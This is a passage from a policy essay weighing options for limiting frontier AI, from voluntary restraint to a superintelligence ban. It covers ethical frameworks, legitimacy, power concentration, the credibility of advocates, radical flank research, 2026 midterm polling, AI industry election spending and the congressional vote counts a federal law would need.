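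Suppose a new road saves a million drivers ten hours a year each but will kill one of them at random. Under the ex ante version, complaints depend on each driver's prospects before anyone knows who will die. A one-in-a-million risk is reasonable to accept for ten hours a year, so nobody has a strong complaint. Under the ex post version, complaints depend on how people will end up. One driver will be dead, and her loss is far greater than any other driver's ten hours. The ex post version is harder to apply to extinction, because AI might kill everyone or no one, so there isn't a certain victim.

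The ex ante version doesn't always favour caution. Suppose launching an AI now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while a ten-year delay would remove the risk. A patient with one year to live would gain 20 more years from treatment if the launch went well, so launching raises her life expectancy from one year to 18.9. Launching costs a healthy student, who has 60 years ahead of her and doesn't need the treatment, six years on average. The patient's complaint against waiting is about three times as strong as the student's complaint against launching.

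If only the strongest individual complaint counts, the patient's complaint takes priority over those of even a million students. Most people would reject that conclusion, so refusing to add up welfare has its own problems. Contractualism is also hard to apply to people not yet born, because a decision about AI will affect who is born.

Compensation can make up for some losses. A government can pay a clerk who loses her job to AI, and could fund the payment by taxing the companies that benefit. But it can't compensate a patient who died waiting for a delayed treatment, or anyone after human extinction. Consent therefore matters most when the harm is irreversible.

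### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is another alternative to adding up expected gains and losses. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is modest because it lets governments act without proof but still requires them to consider the cost. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. Häggström comes close to this when he argues that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small.

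The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Applied to AI, it would forbid launching a system until someone proves it won't kill us, but also forbid delaying it until someone proves that no patient will die waiting. The delay to Golden Rice shows what can happen when regulators examine only a new product's dangers.

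One reply is to apply the principle only to catastrophes from which nobody could recover. Preventing extinction then takes priority over avoiding a delay to medicine, because survivors can still develop the medicine later. This is a good argument for a short pause. It is less convincing for a permanent ban, which could also do irreversible harm, because the benefits would be lost forever and a world government could use the ban to make its power permanent.

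The principle also needs a minimum standard of evidence, or any imagined disaster could stop any project. AI developers' own estimates of the chance of catastrophe and the break-ins of 2026 are enough to justify investigation and safeguards, but people will still disagree about whether they justify a halt.

### Who has the right to choose?

Rost uses several tests from political theory to judge who may exercise authority over AI, and three are particularly useful here. Legitimacy requires that decisions rest on reasons the people affected could reasonably accept. Non-domination requires that those people can challenge and overturn decisions. Subsidiarity means making each decision at the lowest level that can handle it effectively.

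Voluntary restraint does badly on the first two. Amodei publishes long explanations of his choices, but members of the public who reject them can't overrule him. Shareholders can overrule him, but they may want him to go faster. Hadfield and Freedman call this a democratic deficit in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, because private companies choose values for everyone else. They add that self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules by making it look as if someone is already in charge.

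The values of the people in charge may also be unusual. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* criticises the influence of utilitarian ideas on AI companies, and notes that some versions of utilitarianism value the survival of intelligent life, including AIs, above human survival. It isn't clear how many executives believe this, but if they do, members of the public who find it appalling would have no vote on the matter under voluntary restraint.

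Laws do better on democratic consent because voters can replace the people who pass them. Häggström wrote in 2025 that such consent would need elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and a well-informed electorate. Judging by the NBC exit poll, the November 2026 elections partly met the first condition. But the poll result covers both AI and data centres, and data centres also raise worries about electricity bills, so it doesn't show what voters think about extinction. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey in which nearly 70% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. That is good evidence of support for mandatory rules, but little evidence about a ban.

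Even a perfect American election would leave out most of the world, because the United States has only about 4% of its population. Congress could decide how much risk the other 96% must bear, or how long they must wait for new medicines. If Congress does nothing, a few American companies will make those decisions, and foreigners can't vote for them either.

An international agreement could represent more people, but only if they took part in writing it. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections. A treaty between the two could bind chip buyers in Kenya and India without consulting them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a warning because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to other members. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise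 of disarmament talks. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. An AI treaty would be easier to defend if it guaranteed poorer countries access to permitted models and to medicines developed with them.

Hadfield and Freedman suggest a smaller step, in which governments would license independent organisations to verify AI models. A country without its own experts could admit only models verified by a licensed organisation elsewhere in a trusted network. Poorer countries would gain some control without building a regulator, but they would still depend on standards written mostly by richer countries. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

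The principle of subsidiarity is a reason not to let one body decide everything. A school district can decide whether pupils use chatbots, and a national regulator can approve medical devices. The risk of extinction affects every country, so it needs an international decision as soon as one is feasible.

### Where power ends up

Voluntary restraint can concentrate power as well as limit it, because a company that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it to increase its advantage. The effects also depend on who else gets early access. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) models a period in which hostile actors may obtain a withheld capability by other means while selected defenders receive it early. Suppose attackers have a 14% chance of getting a hacking tool within six months. If a typical hospital has a 63% chance of getting the matching defence by then, restricting the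 model to selected defenders may protect patients. If the company gives early access only to its largest customers, and the hospital's chance is 10%, the attackers are more likely than the hospital to be ready first.

Mandatory rules divide power among companies, regulators and courts, although the largest companies may gain too much influence over the regulator. Competing verifiers could reduce that influence, but only if developers can't choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to other agencies, and many of the ratings were far too generous.

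A pause keeps the leading AI developers ahead for a time and gives legislators a chance to decide who should control more capable systems, which is much easier before anyone has one. The risk is that officials will favour friendly companies when deciding who may restart development.

A ban could prevent the greatest concentration of power, in which one company or government controls a superintelligence that nobody else can resist. But it would need a strong enforcer and, as training became cheaper, increasingly wide surveillance. It would also have to apply to the enforcer's own armed forces, or the enforcer could end up with more power than any company has now.

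## How does advocating each option affect its advocates' political position?

Anyone who wants to limit AI has to persuade the people who could impose the limit, and trying can strengthen or weaken the advocate's political position for the next attempt. That position consists of credibility, access to decision-makers, bargaining power, allies, and exposure to retaliation. Advocating a limit can improve some of these and worsen others. For example, a senator who proposes a ban may gain allies among campaigners but lose access to the White House.

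### Warnings that cost something

A warning is more believable if the speaker gives up something that an insincere speaker would keep. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company warning of catastrophe is sincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish an alarming essay, reading one should raise her estimate only to 53%. If 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of insincere ones would postpone a valuable model, a postponement should raise it to 89%.

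The second figure holds only if few insincere companies would delay a model. If 30% of them would also do so, because caution impresses customers or investors, her estimate should rise only to 57%. People can therefore reasonably disagree about how strongly Anthropic's delay to its pretraining suggests sincerity. The company gave up time in a close race, but it first disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale.

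An individual can send a clearer signal. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Wiblin hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours slower AI development. He thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action, though nobody has measured their effect.

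Amodei's critics doubt that he has given up enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it.

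Karpf is particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it, while Anthropic invited its own. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic can pay about $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for a job at the company she was checking. METR has since published an unwelcome finding about how fast Anthropic is speeding up, which is some evidence of independence, but one report can't show that evaluators will stay independent for years.

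Amodei's November proposals are also harder to explain as self-interest than his September ones, because a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict a method that Anthropic uses heavily. But Anthropic's October draft bill would have left the states less freedom than he recommends, and a company's private drafts are better evidence of its aims than what its chief executive publishes.

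Altman's position is harder to judge because OpenAI's leaders have backed different approaches. Altman endorsed pacing, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light federal rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Brockman withdrew from a second gift of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks AI leaders invite regulation while hoping it will have little effect.

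Critics can accuse almost anyone in the AI race of self-interest, so the accusation doesn't show whether a proposal is good. A leading company that asks for a slowdown may want to keep its lead, and a company that is behind may want time to catch up. Musk invited the second suspicion when he signed the 2023 letter and then founded xAI. Investors who oppose regulation also have money at stake. It is fairer to ask whether a company's proposal would still make sense if its strongest rival had written it.

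### Falling behind, and falling out with the government

Amodei's claim that staying in the lead brings influence is plausible but has not been clearly tested, since no leading developer has yet fallen far behind because of its own restraint. Leading may also make a developer less persuasive, because its proposals look self-serving.

There is better evidence that a developer can suffer for limiting how customers use its models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures, which she thought looked like punishment for Anthropic's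 public criticism.

This dispute shows that a company can lose contracts and access, at least for a time, because of its restraint. It doesn't show that asking for slower development has the same effect, because Anthropic had restricted a powerful customer, not proposed a pause. The exclusion also wasn't total, since Amodei was among the executives who signed the White House accord seven months later.

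Trump and Beijing both rejected the September calls for pacing, which suggests that it is hard to appeal to both governments at once. Amodei's promise to preserve the American lead could reassure Washington but not Beijing, while an offer of equal limits might appeal more to Beijing and less to Washington.

### Pledges that replace laws, or lead to them

The White House accord may have had the effect that Hadfield and Freedman fear from self-regulation, because it lets Trump argue that a law is unnecessary. But nobody knows whether Congress would have passed one without the accord.

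Experience with data centres suggests that a pledge doesn't always satisfy the public. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes a White House pledge in which companies promised to help with power supplies and infrastructure costs. Voters in many places later restricted data centres anyway.

A pledge can also make a law easier to write. Leading developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory, so legislators could require something companies had shown to be practical. The political effect probably depends on whether the companies that made a pledge then support making it law.

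### Demands that fail or come too early

People who call for a pause can look foolish even if they judged the risk correctly. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe in each of the next five years. There is then a 77% chance that none will occur in that time, and if none does, many people will conclude that the warning was wrong. Opponents of limits will usually appear to be right, and may gain more trust than their judgment deserves.

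Laboratories ignored the central demand of the 2023 letter, but some of its best-known signatories kept their access to governments. Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee four months after the letter, and Bengio went on to lead an international scientific report on AI safety with the support of about 30 countries. Their careers show that an expert can back a failed demand and remain influential. However, both were eminent before they signed, and a young researcher or a small campaign group might fare differently.

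Musk's case is different because he did what the letter asked others not to do. Failing to get a pause may damage an advocate's credibility less than joining the AI race afterwards.

Campaigners can also lose bargaining power if their demands grow. A company that might accept a six-month pause has less reason to do so if it expects the pause to lead to a ban. The Future of Life Institute's move from a short pause to a conditional prohibition may simply have been a response to greater danger, but opponents can cite it as a reason not to trust a modest request. Opponents' own offers are similarly hard to trust if they accept federal standards only to override stricter state laws.

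### Do extreme demands help moderates?

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate members caused by its more extreme members. In principle, support could rise because people find the moderates more reasonable by contrast, or fall because the extremists make people dislike the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about an activist group whose agenda and tactics varied separately, then about a moderate group whose description was always the same.

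| | Animal rights experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First group's moderate agenda | Better farm conditions and less meat | Phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years |
| First group's radical agenda | End all use of animals for food and other products | End all use of fossil fuels within a year |
| First group's moderate tactics | Peaceful marches and teach-ins | Peaceful marches and teach-ins |
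| First group's radical tactics | Blocking offices, throwing blood on meat trucks, some calls for violence | Damaging company property, throwing stones at employees' cars |
| Average support for the second group after moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Average support for the second group after radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |

In both experiments, one group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. This measure of how widely people's answers vary allows comparison between the experiments, which measured support on different scales. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. The tactics didn't reduce support for climate policies or for the wider aims of the animal rights movement.

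In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss four times as large as the moderate group's gain. A radical agenda lowered the radical group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, but did not reliably change support for the moderates in either experiment.

The result for agendas matters most for AI because Sanders and Casar are pursuing a radical agenda through ordinary tactics, a bill and speeches. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect their proposed ban to make milder rules either more or less popular. The proposal might still help in negotiations by making the FRONTIER Act look like a compromise to other legislators, but the experiments didn't test this, since they measured public support rather than votes in a legislature.

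Simpson and colleagues warn that their study's design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. In real politics, opponents also try to associate moderates with extremists, and moderates try to distance themselves from extremists.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Within about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with the moderate group Friends of the Earth and to support it more. Studying a real protest is more realistic than an online experiment, but it gives weaker evidence of cause because a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time, and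 people who noticed the protest may have differed from those who didn't.

Other results are less encouraging for radicals. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people invented newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering, and 455 people invented articles about an American campaign against fracking. The results were mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. These findings can all be true, because a protest can hurt the people who stage it and help another group.

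All of these studies concern other movements, and the public may see AI differently. A group counts as radical only by comparison with what people already want, so if most voters already favour strong limits on AI, a call for a pause may not seem extreme to them.

### What voters said, and what moved their votes

Supporters of AI rules gained allies in Congress in the November 2026 elections. Voters clearly disliked AI, but it was unclear how this affected their votes. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign dominated by the cost of living and perceived corruption.

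Two polls seem to conflict about how much AI mattered to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills's *Newsweek* panel that AI drove only 1% of votes and came last on the list of issues.

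The polls probably measured different things. A voter can rate several issues as major but choose only one as the main reason for her vote. Someone who chose prices might also blame a data centre for her electricity bill. The subjects also differed, since Cygnal asked about AI while the NBC and CBS figures concern data centres. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So AI can be a minor reason for people's votes and still be something they want Congress to act on.

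Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He also says that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. He is an advocate, but his figure on speed is close to the 64% in September's AP-NORC poll. These results show public support for rules and perhaps for pacing. They are little evidence about support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because none of the questions were about one.

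Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres, including five complete local bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. Other counts differ because they include different measures. Landes, for example, cites about 33 restrictive measures passed, out of roughly 45 on the ballot.

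These votes do not show that voters support limits on frontier models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. A town's ban may also just move a data centre to the next town, without affecting what developers train.

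Opponents of data centres in that survey preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and some link remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But people who already planned to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view, so this doesn't prove that the issue won votes for Democrats.

Two governors became less supportive of data centres before their elections, but one lost and the other won, so their races can't show whether changing position helps. Greg Abbott had promoted Texas as the centre of AI development, but then said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the campaign group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the policy a pause "in name only", and won. According to Mills, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania also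 became more sceptical of data centres and was re-elected.

Some Democrats treated the result as a mandate. Casar called it an "early tremor" of a political earthquake over AI (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called on X for a pause, a new federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence, in line with the Sanders and Casar bill. Her statement may win her allies among campaigners. She sacrificed little by making it, so it doesn't show how much she would give up in negotiations to get a ban.

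### What the money bought

Two political networks with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. When NDTV Profit reported the results, two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
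| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. In the most expensive contest between the networks, the side that spent less won. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Other legislators may have concluded from his defeat that supporting AI rules is risky. But Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

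The victory over Bores also hurt the winners. It mobilised supporters of AI safety and led to the protests at OpenAI before Brockman withdrew his second gift. Both networks then pulled back. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Late spending did little for the industry in close races. An affiliate of Leading the Future supported Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. Crypto or AI groups had spent money in 12 of the competitive races called by the morning after the election, and their side lost nine of them (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Many Republicans lost that day for other reasons, so the count can't show that AI money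 lost anyone votes.

Groups that want stricter rules had mixed results too. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans supported by Public First lost. But the Guardrails Alliance, which also favours AI safeguards, spent over $1 million opposing two candidates, and both lost.

Money from AI companies lets critics accuse both networks of self-interest. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, which is less than 2% of what it spent. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that it didn't use the money for elections. That condition won't convince critics who think Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. Spending on a candidate also doesn't guarantee that they will support the donors' policies. Leading the Future's super PAC spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect,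 who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

### The votes a federal law would need

The elections gave Democrats control of Congress but not the power to pass laws alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and that all 56 Democratic senators and 259 Democratic representatives agree.

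| | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House votes needed | Republican representatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill the president will sign | 60 | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 31 |

Opponents need far fewer votes, since 41 senators can keep a filibuster going and 34 can protect a veto. This gives a network like Leading the Future a bargaining advantage even when the public disagrees with it, because it only has to persuade enough legislators to do nothing.

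Supporters of a more extreme bill need more Republican votes. If 40 House Democrats refused to vote for a ban because of its long prison sentences, supporters would need 71 Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. Rules with milder penalties would lose fewer Democrats and might attract more Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action, but he doubts that Congress could override a veto of a strong one.

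Trump has left some room for a bargain. According to NPR, he told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but that they would probably make deals at some point. In another interview, reported in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), he said his veto meant Democrats would have to come to him, and that he was open to good ideas.

Wiblin suggests several ways to make progress without overriding a veto. Congress could start with measures that both parties like, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft. It could add AI provisions to defence or spending bills, which a president is reluctant to veto because the government needs the money. The Senate could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it rejects. Committees could also make company employees testify under oath, which needs no new law and could give legislators better evidence for future legislation.

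These methods suit reporting rules and funding for regulators better than a pause or a ban. A president might accept a small AI programme to get a defence budget, but a halt to frontier training would be a much larger concession. Advocates of a pause or a ban therefore depend more on a change in Trump's views or a large shift among Republicans. Wiblin guesses that this would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in, and that "ban superintelligence" would then become the popular slogan.

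If he is right, a demand that looks premature in 2026 could quickly become useful. But he also expects that angry legislators who know little about AI would join the debate, and that some might want to punish companies whether or not doing so made anyone safer. He therefore advises supporters to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. Their opponents at Leading the Future intend to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News.
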